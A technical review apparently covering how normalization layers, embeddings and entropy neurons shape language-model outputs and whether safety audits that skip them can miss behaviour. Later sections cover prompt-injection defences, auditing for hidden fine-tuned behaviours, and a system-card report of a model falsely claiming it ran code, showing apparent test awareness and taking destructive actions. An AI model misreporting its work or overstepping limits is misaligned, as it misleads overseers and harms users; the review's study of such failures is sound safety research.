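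Attribution has the same difficulty. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found circuits of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that almost fully account for whether the model chooses a singular or plural verb. These circuits were as compact as those built from sparse autoencoder features. But they ranked the neurons with the RMSNorm scale frozen, scoring each one by its effect on the difference between two logits. An entropy neuron would score close to zero, even though it shrinks that difference when the scale can change. Arora and colleagues do test the circuits on the original model, where the scale is free to change, but only after the ranking has determined which neurons are included.

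A better reason to doubt that the single neuron is the right unit here is that entropy neurons' effects aren't additive. In the three-coordinate example, suppose two neurons each add 4 to the third coordinate, so that the vector is $(3, 0, 8)$ and A's probability is 85.3%. Removing either neuron raises it to 95.3%, a gain of 10 percentage points, but removing both raises it to 99.3%, a gain of 14 points rather than 20. If the two neurons instead add 4 and −4, they cancel, but removing just one lowers A's probability from 99.3% to 95.3%, so each seems to make the model more confident.

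In the example, confidence depends on the total in the third coordinate, regardless of which neurons supplied it. Gurnee and colleagues made a similar suggestion when they found their opposed pair: a model may have one or more general directions for uncertainty. The pair of opposed features in Gemma 2 2B described in the previous section fits this idea, since it tracks the content of such a direction without assigning it to particular neurons. Measuring how much of the final residual vector lies in the weak directions would capture the neurons' combined effect, while ablating them one at a time can give the wrong size or even the wrong sign for that effect.

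## Language models with normalization removed

Ablating a neuron tests only one component that acts through the normalization scale. Removing division by this scale from every layer of a trained model is a stronger test, since it shows what the model can no longer do without it. If the model still works, its logits are a fixed linear function of the final residual vector, so attribution at that step doesn't require freezing the scale.

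### Replacing the scale with a constant

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this with GPT-2 Small. Until then, the only available language transformers without LayerNorm were tiny ones, such as a model with four layers. At most positions in GPT-2, the scale varies little from one text to another, so Heimersheim replaced it with a constant $\bar\sigma$, its average over a few texts:

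$$\text{FakeLN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta.$$

This version uses a single constant scale for all tokens and can be folded completely into the next weight matrix, but it changes the model's output immediately. A frozen scale uses the value recorded at each position, so it reproduces the original output.

Replacing every scale at once broke the model, and fine-tuning couldn't repair it. The loss stayed far above 20 or stopped being a valid number, whereas guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. Heimersheim therefore replaced one scale at a time and fine-tuned in between. The loss jumped after a replacement, sometimes to about 20, and then came back down.

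The first token and the marker for the end of a text have much longer residual vectors than other tokens, so Heimersheim gave them their own constant until late in the process. He also split the normalization before each attention layer into two copies, one for the queries and keys and one for the values (the vectors that a head mixes and passes on). The copy for the values was more sensitive. This may be because a value's size carries over directly into the residual stream, while queries and keys affect only the attention weights, which always sum to 1.

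The whole process used about 500 million tokens and took two hours on one GPU. The best version had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a model fine-tuned in the same way with LayerNorm intact. On The Pile, a broad collection of text and code, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that a difference of 0.05 is like shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

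Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, the largest being GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters. They removed the normalization before the MLP layers first, then the copies for queries and keys, then those for values, and finally the final normalization. In GPT-2 Small, they removed one normalization every two or three training steps and had removed them all by step 104 of 300.

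The original procedure broke down in GPT-2 Large and XL because gradients exploded, so the researchers made two changes. They kept updating each average until the moment of replacement, since the true scales drift during fine-tuning. They also added a second loss that evens out the size of the final residual vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{b,s}\big[(\sigma_{b,s}-\hat\sigma)^2\big].$$

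Here $\sigma_{b,s}$ is the scale at position $s$ of text $b$, and $\hat\sigma$ is the average scale over all positions except first tokens and end-of-text markers. The penalty applies to every position, so it pushes the long vectors of first tokens towards the normal length.

### What removal costs

Fine-tuning alone changes a model, so Baroni and colleagues also trained control models for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place and without the second loss. They measured loss on The Pile and on a filtered version that drops every sequence containing a token that doesn't occur in OpenWebText, the web text used for fine-tuning. These tokens include tabs and several control characters.

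| Model | Original, filtered | Control, filtered | No LayerNorm, filtered | Control, unfiltered | No LayerNorm, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 2.851 | 2.885 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 2.575 | 2.658 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 2.623 | 2.750 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 2.467 | 130.2 |

On filtered text, the models without LayerNorm have a loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the original models but only 0.01 to 0.06 higher than the controls. In GPT-2 Large, nearly all the increase comes from fine-tuning. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap to the controls, so LayerNorm seems to provide a small but lasting benefit.

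The loss of 130 for GPT-2 XL comes from three of the 10,000 unfiltered sequences. The model's median loss per token is 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. In the three sequences, the large losses start just after a line break, at a form feed, a tab or a second line break. The first are between about 50 and 400, but later ones reach the millions. One of the sequences is computer code with a comment that begins "The commands in this file". Each of these ordinary words has a loss between about 11,000 and 141,000, so attention must have passed the disturbance on to them.

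A model with a final normalization can't make errors of this size. RMSNorm fixes the vector's length at $\sqrt{d}$ before the gain, so if $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the unembedding rows of two tokens with the gain folded in, then

$$|z_a - z_b| \le \sqrt{d}\,\|w_a - w_b\|.$$

LayerNorm's bias adds only a fixed amount to this limit. The loss is also bounded, because it can exceed the largest gap between logits by at most the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Without the division, the gaps grow in proportion to the length of the residual vector, so an unusual input that makes the vector a thousand times longer makes the gaps a thousand times larger.

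A second team got a better result on the same text. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, fade out all the normalization layers together instead of one after another. In their version, each layer's output is

$$\beta + g\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma(x)}\odot\gamma + (1-g)\,c\,(x-\mu)\odot\tilde\gamma,$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\tilde\gamma$ is a second gain vector that starts as a copy of $\gamma$, and $g$ falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during fine-tuning. Removing everything at the same time is therefore possible if the change is gradual enough.

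Their GPT-2 XL without any normalization has a loss of 2.65 on unfiltered text, so catastrophic failure isn't inevitable. But its loss exceeds the control's by 0.18 on unfiltered text, about ten times the gap of 0.018 on filtered text, so removing normalization still hurts the model more on unusual text. Its logits are also unbounded. Kanavalau and colleagues list robustness to extreme activations as an open question.

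### Attribution without a final scale

Baroni and colleagues measured the error of direct logit attribution for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They compared each head's attribution to the correct token's logit with the full effect of subtracting the head's output from the final residual vector. The average error was 49% of the average full effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The error was 58% in the control model and exactly zero in the model without LayerNorm.

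The zero follows from algebra. With a constant scale, the logits are $Ax + b$ for some fixed matrix $A$, so subtracting $c$ from $x$ always changes them by $-Ac$. The 49% is the informative result because it shows how inaccurate the usual method is in an ordinary model.

Part of that error may not affect the model's probabilities, because the measurement uses raw logits and the softmax depends only on the differences between them. Suppose two tokens have logits of −100 and −103 under a frozen scale, and recomputing the scale multiplies both by 1.01. They become −101 and −104.03. The first logit has moved by 1, but the gap between the two has grown by only 0.03. Measuring the error in logit differences would show how much of the 49% affects the probabilities.

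Removing LayerNorm didn't make attribution patching more accurate. Baroni and colleagues tested the method by swapping the whole residual vector before each block, where it is known to be especially inaccurate. The error was slightly larger on average without LayerNorm (by 0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers), which is effectively no difference. The model still contains other nonlinearities, namely the softmax in attention and the nonlinear functions in the MLPs.

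### First tokens and attention sinks

In the original GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's residual vector grows from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer, much like the lengths of other tokens' vectors. The second loss encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without that loss. Training with a constant scale also discourages very long vectors, because nothing shrinks them before they enter the next layer.

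Attention to the first token changed much less. The share of heads that give it at least 30% of their attention fell from 55% to 45%, and some of that drop may come from fine-tuning, since the comparison is with the original model and not the fine-tuned control. Most attention sinks therefore don't need a long vector, which agrees with the finding by Sun, Canziani and colleagues that models trained with other normalization layouts have sinks without spikes.

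### Confidence without normalization

Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 Medium was more confident but less well calibrated. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right, rose to 0.034. The preprint gives the original model's error as 0.0019 with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020, so the intended figure is almost certainly 0.019. If so, the gap grew from 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points.

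Entropy neurons act by changing the final normalization scale, so removing LayerNorm should disable them. In GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm, ablating the three strongest has no measurable effect. These neurons still have large output weights that point in the weak directions of the unembedding, so someone who identified entropy neurons from the weights alone would find the same ones in both models and miss that they no longer work in the one without LayerNorm.

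Losing these neurons explains only part of the change. Ablating the three strongest in the original GPT-2 Medium lowers entropy by about 0.09, while removing LayerNorm lowers it by 0.33. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three in the control model lowered its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but their losses still differed by about 0.06. This is possible because models with the same average entropy can make different predictions on individual tokens.

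Another possible cause is how the models learn without a final normalization. With it, lengthening the final residual vector $x$ doesn't change the loss $\ell$, so training has no reason to do so. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that this changes when the normalization is gone. If the correct token has probability $p$ and leads the next-best token by a logit gap of $m > 0$, then

$$\nabla_x \ell \cdot x \le -(1-p)\,m,$$

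so a small training step makes the vector longer. In small models trained on children's stories, removing the final normalization made the logits grow rapidly, and a loss that held the vectors to a fixed size largely prevented this. The second loss of Baroni and colleagues only makes sizes similar to one another, so the common size can still drift upwards. This could account for some of the overconfidence. Comparing the calibration of the two teams' models would test it.

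Unlike GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 XL was slightly less confident without LayerNorm than in the control. Its entropy was 2.396 originally, 2.358 in the control and 2.381 without LayerNorm. Calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025. Baroni and colleagues used a learning rate for XL that was a sixth of the one for Medium, which may have made XL less likely to become overconfident. Entropy neurons also seem to matter less in larger GPT-2 models, whose unembeddings have less distinct weak directions. Removing normalization therefore does not always cause the overconfidence seen in GPT-2 Medium, at least on ordinary text.

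### Whether removable means unimportant

Heimersheim concluded that LayerNorm doesn't play an important role in language modelling, and that linearizing it probably hides no important behaviour. The 2025 preprint by Baroni and colleagues states that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the ICLR 2026 version, states only that these models can perform comparably without LayerNorm.

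The experiments support the narrower claim. The original GPT-2 clearly depends on normalization, since it stops working when constants replace all the scales. The model that works without normalization has been fine-tuned and has different weights. Fine-tuning may have rebuilt some functions of normalization elsewhere in the model, and the model may have lost others with little effect on its average loss. It is hard to tell, for example, why the attention sinks survived. They may never have needed the long vectors, or fine-tuning may have given the heads another way to find the first token.

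Average loss is also a poor measure of what normalization most likely does. It changes little when a model becomes overconfident, and the filter removed the texts on which GPT-2 XL failed. If normalization limits the damage from rare inputs, removing it would have little effect on the loss measured on common ones.

The experiments also do not justify freezing the scale in an ordinary model. They show that a model can learn to work with a constant scale. Attribution, however, applies recorded scales to a model that never learned to work without the division, and the 49% error comes from such a model.

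Heimersheim suggests that researchers study the models without LayerNorm in place of GPT-2 Small, since a full explanation of any capable language model would be an achievement. However, results may not carry over to the original models, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution about using one kind of model as a stand-in for the other.

### Larger models and other designs

GPT-2 XL is the largest model from which either team removed normalization. Baroni and colleagues needed 0.3% to 1% of the original training data. The amount of data grew more slowly than the number of parameters, but computation seemed to grow much faster, and they don't consider their measurements enough for a scaling law. In their 2025 account of the project, they say they started on Pythia models but ran out of time. In their conference talk in April 2026, they still listed the extension to other models as an open question,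 along with the causes of the overconfidence and of the instability during removal.

Normalization can also be removed from at least one variant of GPT-2's design. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a model of GPT-2's scale that uses sparsemax, a relative of softmax that can set attention weights to exactly zero. The aim was a model whose circuits a program can check formally, which normalization makes harder. Replacing all 25 normalization layers during extra fine-tuning on 1.3 billion tokens raised the loss by only 0.0087. This increase is measured against the model before that fine-tuning, so it may understate the effect of replacing the layers.

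Normalization may matter more in looped transformers, which run the same block many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. Small disturbances could grow with every pass. *LayerNorm as Implicit Gain Control in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) finds that LayerNorm counteracts this growth. Its derivative contains the factor $1/\|x\|$, so the block responds less to a change in the activations when they are larger. GPT-2 runs each block only once, so its ability to work without normalization is weak evidence that looped models could too.

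### Training without normalization from the start

Training a model without normalization avoids the question of what fine-tuning has changed. Kanavalau and colleagues came close to this with models of 1 to 30 million parameters, in which they faded out normalization during the original training. The final loss was 0.8% to 1.8% higher than usual. The best-known alternative is Dynamic Tanh, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025. It replaces each normalization layer with

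$$\text{DyT}(x) = \tanh(\alpha x)\odot\gamma + \beta,$$

where training sets the number $\alpha$. The idea came from the observation that LayerNorm's outputs, plotted against its inputs, often form an S-shaped curve like that of tanh, as *SCALAR* (2025) explains. Zhu and colleagues reported that large models for text, images and speech did as well with Dynamic Tanh as with normalization.

Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, found that the effect of replacing LayerNorm with Dynamic Tanh depends on the amount of training data. With a million tokens, Dynamic Tanh lowered the validation loss of a 64-million-parameter model by 27%. With 118 million tokens, it raised the loss by 19%, and by 28% in a 3.78-billion-parameter model. Tanh flattens large inputs, which limits how much a model can memorize, and this helps only when data are scarce. In a Llama-style design, two of six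 runs failed to learn, and Verma traced the failures to the gated MLP that most current models use. All these runs had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, far below the usual 20 or so, so they don't contradict the results of Zhu and colleagues at larger scale.

*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) replaces the tanh in Dynamic Tanh with a similar curve based on the normal distribution, and reports better results than LayerNorm, RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh on images, speech and DNA. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynamic Tanh as fragile in deep language models. Its version keeps inputs out of the flat part of the curve by computing statistics of the activations once per block, which restores some of the normalization that Dynamic Tanh removed.

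Dynamic Tanh would make some attributions simpler and others harder. It acts on each coordinate separately, so in the four-number example a component that adds 18 to the last coordinate would leave the logits of A and B unchanged, and there would be no shared scale to freeze. But tanh isn't linear, so it can't be folded into the next matrix, and a component's contribution to a coordinate depends on what other components add to it. Confidence could still depend on the weak directions. In a real model these directions usually spread across many coordinates, so a large vector along one of them could push many coordinates into the flat part of the tanh curve and weaken the effect of everything else added to them.

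## Whether these sites carry behaviour that matters for safety

The experiments with GPT-2 show that a model can lose its normalization layers and still predict ordinary text almost as well. They don't settle whether someone who checks a model for dangerous behaviour can ignore those layers, or the embeddings and the unembedding. The argument against ignoring them has four steps:

1. These sites change a model's outputs in ways that standard methods don't show.
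2. Some of those changes matter for safety.
3. Analysing the attention and MLP layers wouldn't reveal the changes anyway.
4. So a claim to have interpreted a model must cover these sites.

The evidence for the opening claim is good. The other three hold only in narrower forms.

### Effects that the usual methods miss

Entropy neurons are the clearest example of a mechanism whose effect a common method misses. In several of the models that Stolfo and colleagues tested, these neurons act mainly through the final normalization scale, so attribution that holds that scale fixed misses most of their effect. The embedding table is a simpler case, because a method that leaves it out can't show changes to it.

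Ablating the strongest entropy neurons hardly changes the loss on ordinary text, but the effects can be much larger elsewhere, for example on repeated text. The small effect on ordinary text therefore doesn't show that these neurons are unimportant for safety. A safety assessment must measure the effect on the relevant prompts, such as requests that a model should refuse. Neither Stolfo and colleagues nor Baroni and colleagues measured the effect on such prompts.

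### Carrying a behaviour and modulating it

A site carries a behaviour if its own weights hold what the model has learned about when and how to behave that way. It modulates a behaviour if it only makes the behaviour stronger, weaker or more likely, while other weights hold what the model has learned.

In most of the relevant effects from earlier sections, these sites seem to modulate content that comes mainly from the attention and MLP layers. The weak directions help Qwen3-8B follow a supplied passage instead of its memory, the unembedding influences which tokens a student model picks up from its teacher, and removing normalization made GPT-2 Medium overconfident. Under-trained tokens are harder to classify, because their embedding rows contain almost nothing learned but can still disturb everything that follows.

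Swapping weights between two versions of a model would help to distinguish sites that carry a behaviour from sites that only modulate it. Suppose fine-tuning has given a model a hidden behaviour. An auditor can restore the original embedding table and keep all the other fine-tuned weights. If the behaviour disappears, it depends on the fine-tuned table. The auditor can then put the fine-tuned table into the original model. If the behaviour appears there too, that is good evidence that the table carries what fine-tuning added, because the other layers never learned it. If the table only modulates the behaviour, the first swap might still remove it, but the second should not produce it.

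### When a smaller gap between logits matters

Modulation can matter for safety even if it never changes which token ranks first. When a user asks for something harmful, the model's answer can begin with "Sorry" or "Sure", so the first word is a natural place to look for such an effect. In the four models that *SafeSteer* (2026) covers, the tokens most associated with safe behaviour at the first position are refusal openers such as "I", "Sorry" and "cannot".

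If the logit of "Sorry" is 5 higher than that of "Sure", then "Sure" has a probability of 0.7%. If an entropy neuron then makes the final residual vector two thirds longer, as in the earlier three-coordinate example, the gap shrinks to 3 and the probability of "Sure" rises to 4.7%.

If the program always picks the most probable token, the answer begins with "Sorry" either way. If it samples, answers that begin with "Sure" become about seven times as common, rising from about 6,700 to about 47,400 per million such requests. A user who tries the same request ten times then has a 38% chance of getting at least one such answer, up from 6.5%.

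The sampling settings make a large difference. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Sure" is 0.005% with a gap of 5 and 0.25% with a gap of 3. At 0.1, both are practically zero. Many programs also discard unlikely tokens before they sample. If a program keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 99%, "Sure" can never appear with a gap of 5, because "Sorry" alone exceeds 99%. With a gap of 3, "Sure" stays in with a probability of 4.7%.

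This example supports only limited conclusions. A smaller gap helps whichever token is behind, so if "Sure" leads by 5, the same neuron makes a refusal more likely. If the gaps are all the same size, the neuron increases the total number of harmful openings only when the model favours "Sorry" on more than half of the requests, as one would expect of a model with safety training. An answer that begins with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal. The neuron in the example is also unrealistically strong. If it made the vector only 5% longer, the probability of "Sure" would rise from 0.67% to 0.85%.

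The example shows that modulation can matter for safety, but not that it does in any existing model. Researchers could test this by clipping a model's entropy neurons on harmful requests and counting how often sampled answers comply.

### Training only the normalization gains

Researchers have tested what a single site can do by training it alone and keeping every other weight fixed. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained only the gains and biases of the batch normalization layers in image classifiers and left all other weights random. Sufficiently deep networks reached 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, where guessing gives 10%. Training the same number of randomly chosen parameters elsewhere in the network gave much lower accuracy. The networks performed well partly because the trained gains switched off about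 a third of the random features.

*The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (2023) proves that tuning only the normalization layers of a random network can exactly reproduce any target network, provided that the random network is somewhat larger than the target.

Training normalization gains and biases can adapt an already trained language model to a new task. *LayerNorm* (2024) describes fine-tuning BERT-large, an older text model with 334 million parameters, by training only the 51,202 parameters in its normalization layers. This worked almost as well on tests of language understanding as training all 274,434 bias parameters.

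Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning LayerNorm in Attention*, taught language models to answer questions about images. Their main method trains the normalization layers along with the embeddings, the output matrix and the connector that converts images into vectors. They also tested a version that trains only the normalization layers, about 0.004% of the parameters. Averaged over five benchmarks, this version did 4.3% better than LoRA. Compared with full fine-tuning, it was better at describing images and worse on a broad test of perception and reasoning. On a test of whether models report objects that aren't in the picture, it did worse than full fine-tuning in all three models with 7 billion parameters and better in both models with 13 billion.

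Zhao and colleagues had trained the connector on captioned images in an earlier stage, and the image encoder came from another model, so even this version didn't learn to use images from the gains alone. The gains adjusted how the language model used information that other components supplied.

Gains are also less separate from the layers than these experiments suggest. A gain just before a linear map can be folded into it, so training such gains is a restricted way of training the attention and MLP layers, and an auditor who folds them first would see every change. Folding doesn't work for all gains, however. As Wang and colleagues note, some recent models, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, also normalize the queries and keys inside attention, and no linear map directly follows those gains. In such models, someone could change how attention behaves without changing any weight matrix, even after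 folding.

None of these experiments measured whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that normalization is one of several parts of a transformer that can make refusals fragile.

### Changing only the input vectors

Experiments on input vectors have measured safety directly. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a defence against attacks that hide instructions in material a model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email. They added five tokens to a model's vocabulary and trained only their embeddings, about 20,000 numbers. Half of the training examples contained a hidden instruction, and the model learned to answer these as the unmodified model would have without the instruction. Developers can put the tokens before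 the input when security matters and leave them out otherwise.

On the largest benchmark, simple attacks succeeded 0.24% of the time with the tokens, averaged over four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Defences that retrain the model did about as well, but the other defences tested that leave the model unchanged all let more than 11% of attacks through. The tokens were less effective against attacks that use the model's gradients to find the most damaging text, reducing their success rate from 95.2% to 48.8%.

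In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) adjusted the vectors of existing tokens while the model was in use. For each prompt, they looked up the vectors as usual and changed only that copy, leaving the stored embedding table and all other weights as they were.

Let $X$ be the matrix of a prompt's vectors. The model generates an answer, and OpenAI's moderation service gives it a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 kinds of harm. The highest of these scores is $\Phi(X)$. If it is 0.1 or more, the method looks for a change to $X$ that lowers it. The service doesn't supply gradients, so the method estimates a direction by adding random noise and seeing how the score responds:

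$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i.$$

Each $U_i$ is a matrix of random numbers, and $\mu$ sets the size of the noise. The method moves $X$ a fixed distance against $g$ and keeps it close to its original direction. It repeats this up to ten times, stopping once the score falls below 0.1.

The next table shows how many prompts led to answers that the service flagged as harmful. WildJailbreak prompts disguise harmful requests, for example as role play, while HarmBench prompts make them openly.

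| Model | WildJailbreak (2,000 prompts), before | After | HarmBench (400 prompts), before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 165 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 218 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini 4B | 126 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 278 | 59 | 42 | 14 |

The changes were so small that each vector stayed closest to its own token's row, so converting the vectors back into text would have given the original prompt. Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that the embedding layer offers more control over a model than its role as a simple lookup table would suggest.

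The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the method lowered the score of the same service that counted the harmful answers. A harmful answer that the service missed would count as a success. It is also unclear how much the estimated direction matters. In Llama, using a single random sample per step worked about as well as using many. RESTA, an existing defence that adds random noise to several copies of the vectors and takes a majority vote, left 199 of Llama's 218 prompts flagged, but it doesn't use a harm score to determine when to stop. A fairer comparison would use random steps with the method's own stopping rule.

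Saglam and Kalogerias reversed the method to look for harmful answers, but it failed. They see this as a sign that safety training makes the area around a prompt resistant to small changes. But they note that the starting scores were usually so low that the method had no signal to follow, so the failure is weak evidence about whether harmful vectors exist nearby.

### Control is not storage

These experiments show that a site can control a behaviour, but not that ordinary training stores the behaviour there. The five defensive tokens can't contain a description of every possible hidden instruction, so the model's layers must already be able to tell a user's request from the material that comes with it. The tokens make the model act on that distinction. Saglam and Kalogerias likewise write that their method strengthens a model's existing safety training and can't fully replace it. They suggest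 limited safety training and smaller embeddings as reasons for the poor result in Gemma 3 1B.

The design of the experiments also forces the result, because when every other weight is fixed, whatever the model learns has to go into the site that remains. The 2024 paper *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* describes an extreme case, in which training adjusts only the embeddings and the unembedding while the layers keep their random starting weights. These models learned four algorithmic tasks perfectly, and everything they learned is in the embeddings and unembedding. Ordinary training changes all the weights together, so it doesn't force a behaviour into one place.

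A prompt can control a model that has learned nothing. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a transformer with random weights, embeddings included, estimate a function. The transformer averages known examples, giving more weight to those close to the point in question. All the information about the function comes from the prompt, so it enters the model through the embedding table but isn't stored there.

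For some threats, it is enough to show that a site can control the behaviour. If someone deliberately alters a model's embedding table before sharing the model, it doesn't matter where ordinary training would have put the behaviour. An auditor could detect the change by comparing the model with a trusted copy, but only if the comparison includes the embedding table. For a behaviour that arises by accident during training, the swap tests described above would give much better evidence than training one site alone.

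### Whether analysing the layers is enough

There is a good argument that studying the attention and MLP layers would not miss these effects, because those layers and the residual stream between them already contain all the evidence. Everything a component writes goes into the stream, where researchers can read it. The embedding starts the stream, and an entropy neuron is an ordinary MLP neuron whose output anyone can record.

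But you can't tell what a vector does from the vector alone, because its effect can depend on how the model normalizes it. In the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm, the entropy neurons look the same as before but have lost their effect. In the earlier example, a neuron turns the final vector $(3, 0, 0)$ into $(3, 0, 4)$. The gap between the two logits shrinks from 5 to 3 if the model divides by the vector's length, but stays at 5 if it always divides by 3, even though the neuron's output and the final vector are the same in both cases.

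Ablating the neuron and recomputing the scale reveals its full effect, but attribution with a frozen scale does not. The claim that analysing the layers wouldn't reveal these effects is therefore too strong.

It is also correct for some comparisons of weights. A model with the five defensive tokens has the same attention and MLP weights as one without them, so a method that examines only those weights would find no difference, even though the first model ignores hidden instructions and the second often obeys them. A method that records activations could find a difference, since the tokens change what the layers compute. But activations recorded two thirds of the way through a model can't contain anything that the last-layer neurons add.

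### What the evidence in system cards covers

Some developers now cite interpretability in system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and safety tests that accompany its release. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

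Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, explains its method in more detail. Anthropic had another Claude model examine transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, looking for places where the monitored model's internal state differed from what it wrote. The company used a natural language autoencoder, introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in which one language model describes an activation vector in words and a second tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of vectors from the residual stream.

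In one case, Mythos 5.1 had coded a new computer opponent for a browser game and wrote that the second version won "in my runs", although it couldn't run anything. The descriptions of its activations at those words included "never actually ran it in the session". Anthropic found ten such patterns, including apparent awareness of being tested that the model's output didn't mention. Anthropic concluded that none indicated significant misalignment.

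The evidence covers residual stream vectors at single tokens, all from an early snapshot of the model, not the released version. The section doesn't specify which layers the vectors come from, how accurately the descriptions reconstruct them, or which parts of the model the method leaves out. By design, the method doesn't analyse how later layers, the final normalization and the unembedding turn a vector into an output.

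This omission probably matters little in the browser game example, because the claim that the model represented its result as invented is about what the vector contains. It would matter more if Anthropic had claimed that this representation caused the model's next words. It would also matter more if Anthropic had claimed that the model had no hidden intentions of some kind, because that claim would depend on how thorough the search for them was.

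Researchers who claim to have explained an output completely, or to have ruled out a behaviour, must either examine these sites or give evidence that they don't matter for the behaviour in question. They needn't cover every site if they claim only to have interpreted one feature or circuit. Since no current method explains everything in a large model, it is more useful to require developers to state what their evidence covers than to require a complete explanation.

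Questions about coverage differ by method. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features, among other methods. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, the company used a sparse autoencoder on one layer about two thirds of the way through that model and used gradients to find important features. Gradients can account for small changes in the normalization scale, which attribution graphs freeze.

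### What a coverage statement should name

A system card or safety case could make these differences clear in a few lines. For each claim that depends on interpretability, the statement should name:

- the sites that the method omits, including the share of the parameters they hold, and the layers and model version that any activations come from;
- the sites that the method freezes or replaces with a linear approximation, and whether the tests of the method froze them too;
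- the measured error that results, in terms of the behaviour that the claim is about.

The table applies this to two methods from earlier sections and to the evidence in the September 2026 system card.

| Evidence | Omitted | Frozen | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's decomposition of a small model's weights | Embedding and unembedding, 58% of the parameters | Nothing | Loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94 with only the important parts |
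| Attribution graphs for an 18-layer model | Contents of the embedding and unembedding | Attention patterns and normalization scales | Normalized squared error of about 0.4 one layer after a change, leaving out errors from frozen attention |
| Text descriptions of activations in Mythos 5.1 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The errors in this table measure general accuracy, so they don't show how far to trust a claim about refusals. A method can reproduce average loss well and still miss what makes a model comply with a harmful request. For such a claim, the relevant error is the difference between the predicted and actual change in refusal rate, measured on harmful requests with the sampling settings that users get. The worst cases should appear next to the average, because a model can fail badly on a few unusual texts, as one version of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm did.

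Measuring the error from a frozen final scale takes little extra work. Researchers who already ablate a component can compute the logits twice, once with the recorded scale and once with a recomputed one, and report both. If the refusal rate is the same either way, they have good reason to keep using the simpler method for that claim. Omitting the embedding table is harder to justify with a single number.

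People outside the company would benefit most from such statements, because they usually can't run these tests themselves. Some already review system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for instance, assesses how transparent and verifiable that card is and compares it with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. If a developer doesn't disclose that it froze a scale or omitted a table, reviewers can't judge whether doing so undermines a claim.
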